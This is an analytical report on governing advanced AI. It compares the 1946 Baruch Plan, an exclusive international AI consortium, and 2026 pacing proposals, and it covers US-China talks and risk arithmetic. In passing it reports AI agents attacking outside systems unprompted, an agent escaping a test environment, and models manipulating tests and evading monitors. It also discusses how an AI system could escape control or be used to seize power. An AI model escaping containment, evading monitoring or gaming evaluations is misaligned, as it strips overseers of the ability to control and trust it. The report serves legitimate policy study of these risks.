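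Another explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any version. After August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

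American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to produce a bomb soon, so he saw little reason to trade away the American lead.

Even two more willing governments would have faced a hard problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, the evidence about Stalin makes it hard to believe that a more tactful negotiator could have succeeded.

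Stalin's attitude has little bearing on AI, but the conflict between openness and security would arise again. Zaidi and Dafoe list other reasons AI would be harder to control. Private companies lead its development, and it already has great economic value. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before the talks began, whereas the dangers of AI may seem theoretical until it is too late. However, Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less sharply opposed interests. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had officially proposed to give it up, which shows how quickly a shock can change what governments will consider.

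People who want to govern AI draw opposite lessons from this history. ControlAI sees the plan as a missed alternative to decades of nuclear near-disasters and wants to revive its aims. It argues that giving up sovereignty over a weapon is largely symbolic. This is hard to accept, since the Soviet Union would have given up control of its uranium and the United States its most powerful weapon. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. An example of partial enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments created in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch's Authority.

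### An exclusive consortium for AI

The fullest proposal for a single international AI developer is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI systems above a set amount of computing power. They suggest 10²⁴ operations, the figure MIRI later chose for its cap. Work on specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue elsewhere. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, argues that a global compute cap would let the consortium do its research without being drawn into a race.

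Member states would require cloud computing companies to block training runs above a computing threshold and would check one another's enforcement. They would also deny advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. The plan would thus control computing power as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs, while no discovery in 1946 was reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the threshold over time.

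They do not explain how members would stop a great power that stayed outside and made its own chips. In the late 1940s, some Americans suggested solving the equivalent nuclear problem by force. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed in 1949 that the United States bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

Researchers inside the consortium would first try to build systems about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more powerful systems; if not, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. After passing strict background checks, they would work in separate teams on machines with no internet connection, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

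They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. The project hid its purpose from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who worked on it, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A finished AI model would be an even more tempting target, because a spy who copied the file would have the product itself, not just instructions for making it.

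Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as medical discoveries made with specialized systems. The consortium could share these with every member at almost no extra cost. General systems that could automate much of the economy might follow, and members would divide the profits equitably. The proposal does not define an equitable share or specify how members would vote, and it leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

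The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would postpone any joint project until its halt ended. The advantage is that governments could test their inspections before anyone resumed the dangerous work. The consortium proposed in 2023, by contrast, would have to both enforce the ban and run an advanced laboratory from the start.

### Joint projects that leave rivals free

Many people who favor a joint project call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member governments share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone, and its scientists publish their results. But CERN doesn't require anyone else to stop doing particle physics, and the United States ran its own large collider near Chicago until 2011.

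Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to operate communications satellites, is another possible model. Its members invested in a shared network and voted in proportion to their investment. At first the United States held a majority. Members had to consult Intelsat before setting up a competing international system, but countries outside it were free to compete. In 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik.

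An AI project on either model could pool money and talent, but only the exclusive consortium would be a monopoly.

| | Exclusive consortium | CERN model | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the system | Member states jointly, with no voting rules yet | Member governments, with one vote each | Investing members, with votes weighted by investment |
| Who benefits | All members, through shared discoveries and profits | Anyone who can use the published research | Investors, through returns, and customers, through the service |
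| How members stop outsiders | A ban on large training runs, backed by chip controls | They do not | They do not, though members must consult before competing |
| What happens if the project loses control of a system | Staff should have stopped earlier, and isolation might contain it | No provision | No provision |

An AI project would need an answer to the last question, but CERN and Intelsat offer none because a collider or a satellite cannot escape its operators. The best available answer is the consortium's rule of stopping without proof of safety, but it works only if researchers recognize the danger in time. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves note that some abilities of AI models became evident only after millions of people had used the models. A sealed laboratory would have far fewer users and might miss the warning signs. If a system did escape, no other developer would have one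 of similar strength to help contain it. With several rival projects, another developer might have one, but there would also be more projects that could fail.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much exclusivity matters. Suppose five companies are each trying to build superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Suppose also that a more careful joint project would have a 5 percent chance of losing control.

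| Projects under way (invented numbers) | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|
| Five companies | 41% |
| Five companies and the joint project | 44% |
| Two companies and the joint project, after three have merged into it | 23% |
| The joint project alone | 5% |

A joint international project makes the world slightly less safe if it only adds another competitor to the AI race. It makes the world safer if it absorbs rivals, and it helps most if nobody else is allowed to continue developing frontier AI.

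Exclusivity might be possible without a ban. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, classify a "CERN for AI" as a monopoly, in which one actor has exclusive control and deters others from entering. They suggest that powers such as the United States and the European Union might, by pooling their resources, pull so far ahead that even other great powers would give up competing. Such a lead would be hard to win if Chinese developers stay as close behind as Wildeford and Delaney estimate. The Chinese government would also probably see the project as a bid for dominance, which, according to MAIM, states would sabotage.

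### What the precedents support

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply to developing, spreading or using the technology. They find that nonproliferation is the only multilateral approach with a strong record for powerful military technologies. Under this approach, a few states keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, and stop it from spreading further.

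They find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The great powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. The United States accepted limits on missile defenses while the defenses worked poorly, and left the ABM Treaty once they began to look practical. The only precedent for an international monopoly is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. A verified halt among the great powers therefore has as little historical support as a monopoly.

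Nonproliferation suits a danger that levels off. Once the superpowers could both retaliate after an attack, additional warheads were worth little, and they could agree to limits. If every advance in AI brings more power and more risk, the few states that hold the technology will keep racing one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider nonproliferation the most feasible multilateral approach, but think it is too early to tell whether nonproliferation, verified limits or a monopoly would work best for AI.

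The main advantage they see in a monopoly is that it needs less intrusive monitoring, for the same reason the consultants gave in 1946. Rules that let national laboratories continue under supervision lack this advantage, but a complete halt has it too. A monopoly's researchers would also keep making discoveries that could leak, a risk that a halt avoids. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same abilities from smaller models. If it became public, other developers could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable.

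### Keeping the single developer in check

Whoever controlled the world's only superintelligence might be able to control everyone else, because there would be no rivals able to resist. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a group of states might take over the consortium and shut out the others, or that the organization itself might seize power. Poorer countries would have particular reason to distrust it. The Soviet Union had the same fear in 1946. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, predicted that any controlling body would probably be American in practice.

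One proposed safeguard would require several major powers to approve each training run with a cryptographic key, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. Either could then block a run it feared. If one of them refused every request, the monopoly would have to stop training models, which people worried about loss of control might welcome. But training keys would not prevent misuse of a finished model, so the most powerful models would have to require keys for use as well.

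A cruder safeguard is to build the laboratory where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. MAIM relies on the same kind of vulnerability, though here the rivals would share a single target. An attack would be useless if someone had already copied the model to another country, and members without long-range weapons would gain no protection of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the consortium might lack the physical means to dominate the world, just as a scientific agency would lack the missiles to deliver a warhead. This is less reassuring for an AI system that might be able to wage cyberwar or design new weapons.

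The consultants of 1946 wanted the Authority to take on no more than security required, and they suggested that the Security Council oversee it much as Congress oversees American agencies. These ideas would carry over to AI fairly easily, but spreading the Authority's plants among many countries would not. Giving several governments a copy of the most advanced model would prevent any one of them from monopolizing it, but each copy would be another chance for theft or escape. Under the 1946 plan, a country that seized a plant would also still have needed months to make a bomb, whereas a thief could run a stolen model as soon as they had enough chips.

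The acceptable risk of a takeover by a monopoly depends partly on how the five competing companies would fail. In the invented example, the joint project alone has a 5 percent chance of losing control, compared with a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five companies would. If a takeover would be as bad as a loss of control, the monopoly is safer as long as the chance of a takeover is below about 38 percent. That assumes the companies' failures are independent. If they all use similar methods, a hidden flaw might affect every system or none, and the combined risk would be close to 10 percent. The takeover threshold would then fall to about 5 percent. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher if one of the companies, or its government, might also use superintelligence to seize power.

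## Agreed slowing: the pacing proposals and US-China talks of 2026

Pacing would let the companies now working toward superintelligence keep building more capable systems, but more slowly and under limits that also applied to their rivals. A halt or an international monopoly would take superintelligence away from these companies. Pacing gained influence in the second half of 2026, mainly because people inside the leading companies took it up.

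### The companies call for a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI could sign alongside Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic.

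On September 12 Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

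His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Similarly, some banks already have regulators' supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

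Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI and sells data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right." Agreeing in public was easy. ABC News pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but competition and a White House determined to stay ahead of China pushed them not to.

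There is some evidence of restraint. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests the opposite, but most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the figure cannot show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

### A ceiling that can rise

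On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI systems do. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

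As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal did not suggest a level for the first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit without a number does not restrain anyone yet. But the rule for raising the limit would still matter if companies followed it, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

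If a company reached a threshold and found that its monitoring no longer worked, it would have to stop there until someone invented a better method. If nobody ever did, the halt would be permanent, and pacing would have become prohibition. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle, since they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In practice, the result depends on who judges the safeguards, because a company that judged its own would have a strong reason to find them sufficient.

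Amodei prefers speed limits, which mostly postpone capabilities rather than forbid them. The exception is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors on their own. A speed limit in the legislation he outlined in November would prevent this. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so his version of pacing is closer to stability management than to prohibition.

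### Perplexity as a yardstick

Setting a ceiling requires a scale to measure against. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's scores on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) scores each prediction by its "surprisal", which is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction scores near zero, and the score rises as *p* falls.

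In an invented example, a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 4, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would average 1 bit and have a perplexity of 2.

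Researchers usually report the average itself, called the loss or log-perplexity. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), OpenAI measured its models on computer code it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scores about 0.904. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as is common, perplexity would fall from about 2.5 for GPT-4o to about 2.0 in that range.

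He also expects today's methods of checking AI systems to work less well in that range, and models to become more aware that they are being tested. He argues that developers should therefore commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone. His example of a milestone is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

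Unlike a compute cap, a fixed limit on loss does not become looser as training methods improve. A METR employee, speaking personally, made a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

### Kaplan's objections

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. If another company's model split the same passage into eight shorter tokens and predicted it equally well, the total surprisal would still be 8 bits, but the average would fall from 2 bits per token to 1 and the perplexity from 4 to 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the ceiling. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. The companies would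 also have to use the same test text, which they do not do now.

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing that loss alone would be a poor limit. Loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on a general capability index.

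| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o3 is considerably more capable. Across three successive versions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in loss.

Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on pretraining scores set just beyond GPT-4's in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted nearly all of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit set today would probably restrict developers more.

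Kaplan also warns that a company could shift its score by changing how it trains or tests a model, and that a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The 1972 limits on missile launchers similarly pushed the United States and the Soviet Union toward adding warheads. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while losing very little useful ability. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to game, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

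Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how well people oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger of losing control, but they are harder to turn into a single threshold that everyone can recognize. Most of the data would also come from the companies' own records.

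### How a capability ceiling differs from a warhead ceiling

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. He writes that the caps limited the possible destruction while leaving each country its deterrent. The comparison works for the political bargain, since each side would give up a little speed and keep most of its strength. It is weaker as a comparison between the things being limited, missiles and the speed of AI development.

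Under New START, a country that hid a few extra warheads would have gained almost nothing. A small violation of an AI capability ceiling could matter much more, because nobody knows which abilities appear at which test score. A mistake in setting a warhead ceiling was also tolerable. The SALT limits were far too generous, but both sides could still deter an attack. If negotiators set an AI ceiling too high, developers might lose control of a system that complied with it.

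A capability ceiling would limit how good models are but not how many copies run, whereas warhead ceilings limited the number of weapons and often left their quality alone. Two countries whose best models were at the limit could still compete to build more data centers and run more copies, and a country running a million copies would be far stronger than one running a thousand. A ceiling meant to preserve a balance of power would therefore need a second limit, on computing power or on how governments use the models.

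The limit on deployed long-range warheads fell between START and New START, whereas OpenAI's ceiling would rise as safeguards improve. Arms control ceilings at least allowed for less danger over time, but a rising ceiling reduces the danger only if safeguards improve faster than capabilities.

### Would China agree to stay second?

Amodei says pacing could buy time without giving up the American lead in AI. But Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

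The type of limit matters here. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country normally advances one step a month and the United States starts six steps ahead. The table shows their positions after two years.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | United States | China | Time China needs to reach the US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, normal progress | 30 | 24 | 6 months |
| Both at half speed | 18 | 12 | 12 months |
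| A shared ceiling at step 20 | 20 | 20 | None |
| No agreement, and US progress speeds up fivefold in the second year | 78 | 24 | 54 months |

Halving everyone's speed doubles the American lead in months, while a shared ceiling removes it because the leader has to wait there until the follower catches up. If both countries care mainly about their relative position, the United States should therefore prefer a speed limit and China a ceiling. China still has a reason to accept a speed limit, as the last row shows. If automated research is about to turn a lead of months into one of years, being six steps behind is much better for China than the likely alternative.

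Chinese officials may not see US-Soviet nuclear coordination as an encouraging precedent. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in which its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had built up nuclear coordination over more than a decade. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is thin evidence, since it is one remark reported in an opinion column.

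Goldstein and Salib want the United States to back its offer of a mutual agreement by being prepared to threaten "throttling", or trade restrictions that hold China back, if China doesn't join. The threat makes having no agreement worse for China. To illustrate with invented values, if a pacing deal were worth 35 to China and no deal were worth 40, China would prefer no deal. If throttling cut the value of no deal to 25, China would prefer the pacing deal.

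Such a threat works only if the United States would not carry it out if China agreed. The obvious thing to restrict is the supply of advanced chips, but many of those restrictions already exist. Anthropic's public policy chief has called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking agreement on safety. If the controls stay whatever China does, they give it no reason to sign. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the choice in December 2026 as between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, with a middle path more likely. Goldstein and Salib's plan requires controls that are strict enough to hurt China but still negotiable. Pressure could also make China more determined to produce its own chips, which would weaken the threat in later years.

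Goldstein and Salib have favored cooperation since at least 2025. After DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that China's advances made collaboration the rational American response.

### Chips that could reassure both sides

Even a fair agreement would fail if either government thought the other was secretly pulling ahead. The chips that Aarne and Petrie study might reassure both governments. A processor built into each chip could support claims about past training, such as the size of a run. It could also support claims about future training, for example with a lock that stops the chip from joining a run above the agreed limit. If both countries' chips carried the same lock, neither government would have to fear a sudden jump in the other's training.

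China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a lock designed by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides could design the processor together and justify every choice, which would make it hard to hide a weakness. If the two sides could not cooperate that closely, each chip could carry two processors, one from each side. The device would lock whenever the two gave different results, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative cost of 10 percent of the chip's price for this design, instead of 5 percent with a single processor.

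Inspectors would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose closely examining a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices. If a government had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance rises to more than 99 percent with 5,000 tampered chips, but is only 0.1 percent with one. Sampling is therefore likely to expose the large-scale tampering that a secret training run would need, but unlikely to prevent the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

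If the mechanism that licenses chips to operate contained a deliberate flaw, one side might be able to restrict the other's data centers without warning and upset the balance that the locks are meant to protect. The locks would also not cover older chips, which governments would have to register and monitor separately.

Better algorithms are the harder problem, because a chip that counts operations cannot detect them. To keep a balance, the agreement would need capability tests of finished models and regular changes to the limits. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly but that very strong assurance would take longer. Companies now propose to slow down within months, but MIRI estimated in 2025 that reliable monitoring devices inside chips were still two to five years away.

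### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have made the most progress on crisis communication. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation over the hotline could help and might keep the second country from treating an accident as an act of war. Neither government has to give up any capability to have a hotline.

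One hopeful precedent comes from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But both agreements came only months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that Chinese leaders have no similar experience to draw on. It also doubts that the American and Chinese governments' 2024 promise to leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to humans can serve as a model. That promise did not constrain China's development of AI, and a serious safety agreement probably would.

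Safety standards have advanced mainly inside the United States. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The auditors may find dangerous practices, but the commitments do not limit what companies may build.

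Other governments have issued appeals, including the Paris Call and a call by 22 countries for control of frontier models. An appeal can build support for a limit, but it does not specify when a particular developer should stop.

Limits on AI development remain proposals. The Shenzhen declaration in November set no limits, even on nuclear weapons. At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders were still asking companies to agree on a first threshold. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued before the September talks that important groups might not take up pacing until one or both governments called it a priority, or at least a possibility.

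Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The ranking makes sense because each step would require governments to reveal more and give up more. It also means the achievable agreements deal mostly with misuse, while the danger that prompted the call for pacing was loss of control.

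Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would get around this by negotiating when to slow down instead of how fast to go. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (the international anti-money-laundering body), proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly skillful attempts to manipulate tests. When the signs appeared, certain kinds of development would slow or stop before the dangerous ability arrived.

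Such an agreement should be easier to sign because neither side would have to accept a permanent limit on its pace of development or share the other's values. But most of the warning signs would appear inside companies, where a rival government cannot see them. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice. If the leading country expected to reach the warning signs first, it would also expect to have to slow down first. A country that had signed calmly might find it much harder to comply when that time came.

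### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow AI development to preserve their lead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote.

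The suspicion is reasonable, because if every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead for longer, as the United States does in the example above. Expensive audits also burden small companies more than large ones. The suspicion applies less to a shared ceiling, which lets others catch up. A ceiling might even hurt the leaders, who would have spent billions on data centers but could not yet sell what those centers could produce.

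Some of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as self-protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants a federal law to set a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and that he says following it should not shield a company from lawsuits. An industry writing rules to suit itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Employees of competing companies also signed the July statement. None of this proves that the motives are pure, but whether or not they are, someone other than the companies should set the limits and check them.

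People who favor a ban object instead that pacing allows what governments ought to forbid. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and drawing others along. He considers even its safety practices badly inadequate for what it is trying to build. Davidmanheim thinks governance should begin with a halt to all training until there are agreed rules. Stein-Perlman adds that limits on finished models let companies keep accumulating better algorithms. If someone stole those algorithms, or the agreement ended, the capabilities held back could arrive all at once.

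Amodei replies that a halt would hand the lead to authoritarian states and give up great benefits, and that today's models are an excellent source of knowledge about how to build AI safely. His point about authoritarian states is an argument against a unilateral halt. It is weak against a halt that China also joined, unless such an agreement is impossible, in which case a worldwide speed limit may be impossible too. His claim about research is stronger, because researchers can learn things from current models that they could not have learned from those of 2023. But they could also study current models during a halt, so this claim supports continued training only if safety research needs even more capable systems.

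Whether pacing would be enough depends on how long that research takes. If one or two years are enough to make advanced AI controllable, pacing could prevent a disaster with far less sacrifice than a long prohibition. If the problem takes decades, pacing would only delay the same danger a little. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that continuing is safe, even if it is. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment with a company whose income depends on continuing.

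## Would a stable AI balance make the risk permanent?

Under pacing or MAIM, several rivals would stay at the frontier while researchers worked on safety. If that work took decades, the balance would have to last as long. A danger that looks tolerable in any one year can become very likely over that time, and governments have little reason to hurry to replace a balance that works from year to year.

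### How yearly risk adds up

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before. If it is always *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵀ

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of survival is about 61 percent after 50 years and 37 percent after 100. With any constant risk, however small, the chance of survival keeps shrinking toward zero. In his 1980s essay *Nuclear War*, Martin Hellman compares this to Russian roulette. A player whose revolver has 600 chambers instead of six can expect to live a hundred times as long, but will still eventually die if he keeps playing.

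If the hazard keeps falling fast enough, the chance of survival levels off instead of approaching zero. For example, if the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to about 20 percent over all future time, and the chance of survival settles at 82 percent.

| Hazard rate (invented numbers) | Survival after 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
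| 1% every year | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% every year | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| 1%, halving each decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3%, halving each decade | 56% | 55% | 55% |

It takes about 60 years for an arrangement that starts at 3 percent annual risk and improves to overtake one that stays at 1 percent, so its first decade is a poor guide to how the two compare in the long run. But a low constant risk can be good enough for a long time. At 0.1 percent a year, people are better off for about two centuries than if the risk started at 1 percent and halved each decade.

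Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general condition for humanity's long-run survival: the yearly hazards, added up over all future time, must come to a finite total. Stopping technological progress does not achieve this alone, because the yearly hazard then stays at the same level. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions a standoff would probably end in catastrophe.

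### What is the hazard rate of the nuclear balance?

The nuclear standoff is the obvious real case for estimating a hazard rate, but estimates vary widely. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk of a major nuclear war at roughly 1 percent a year, though anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent would fit his estimate. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to reach a similar figure for nuclear war of any kind.

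Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. The table spreads those estimates evenly over 21 years.

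| Estimate | Event | Yearly hazard | Chance of avoiding it for 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | 1% (0.33% to 3%) | 37% (72% to 5%) |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 33% |
| Rethink Priorities | US-Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 68% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 78% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 95% |

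Estimates of the annual risk differ partly because they define the event differently, but much of the spread reflects ignorance of the true rate. Hellman counts 66 years of mutual deterrence without a nuclear war. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of going that long without one would be about one in a thousand, so that rate is almost certainly too high. The chance would be 13 percent at a 3 percent annual risk and about 50 percent at 1 percent, so the record cannot rule out either rate.

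Near misses add some information, but people interpret them differently. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis may account for more than a tenth of all the risk in those 66 years. Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy both took part in the deliberations during the crisis, but Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If such a crisis happens once in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly hazard of 0.5 to 0.8 percent from crises of this kind alone, and Bundy's imply 0.015 percent.

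It is even less certain whether the hazard has fallen. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and could not determine whether the overall risk was rising or falling. The risk can also jump in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, the former US secretary of state, explaining American caution over sending long-range weapons to Ukraine. He said that even a rise from 5 to 15 percent in the chance of Russian nuclear use was extremely serious.

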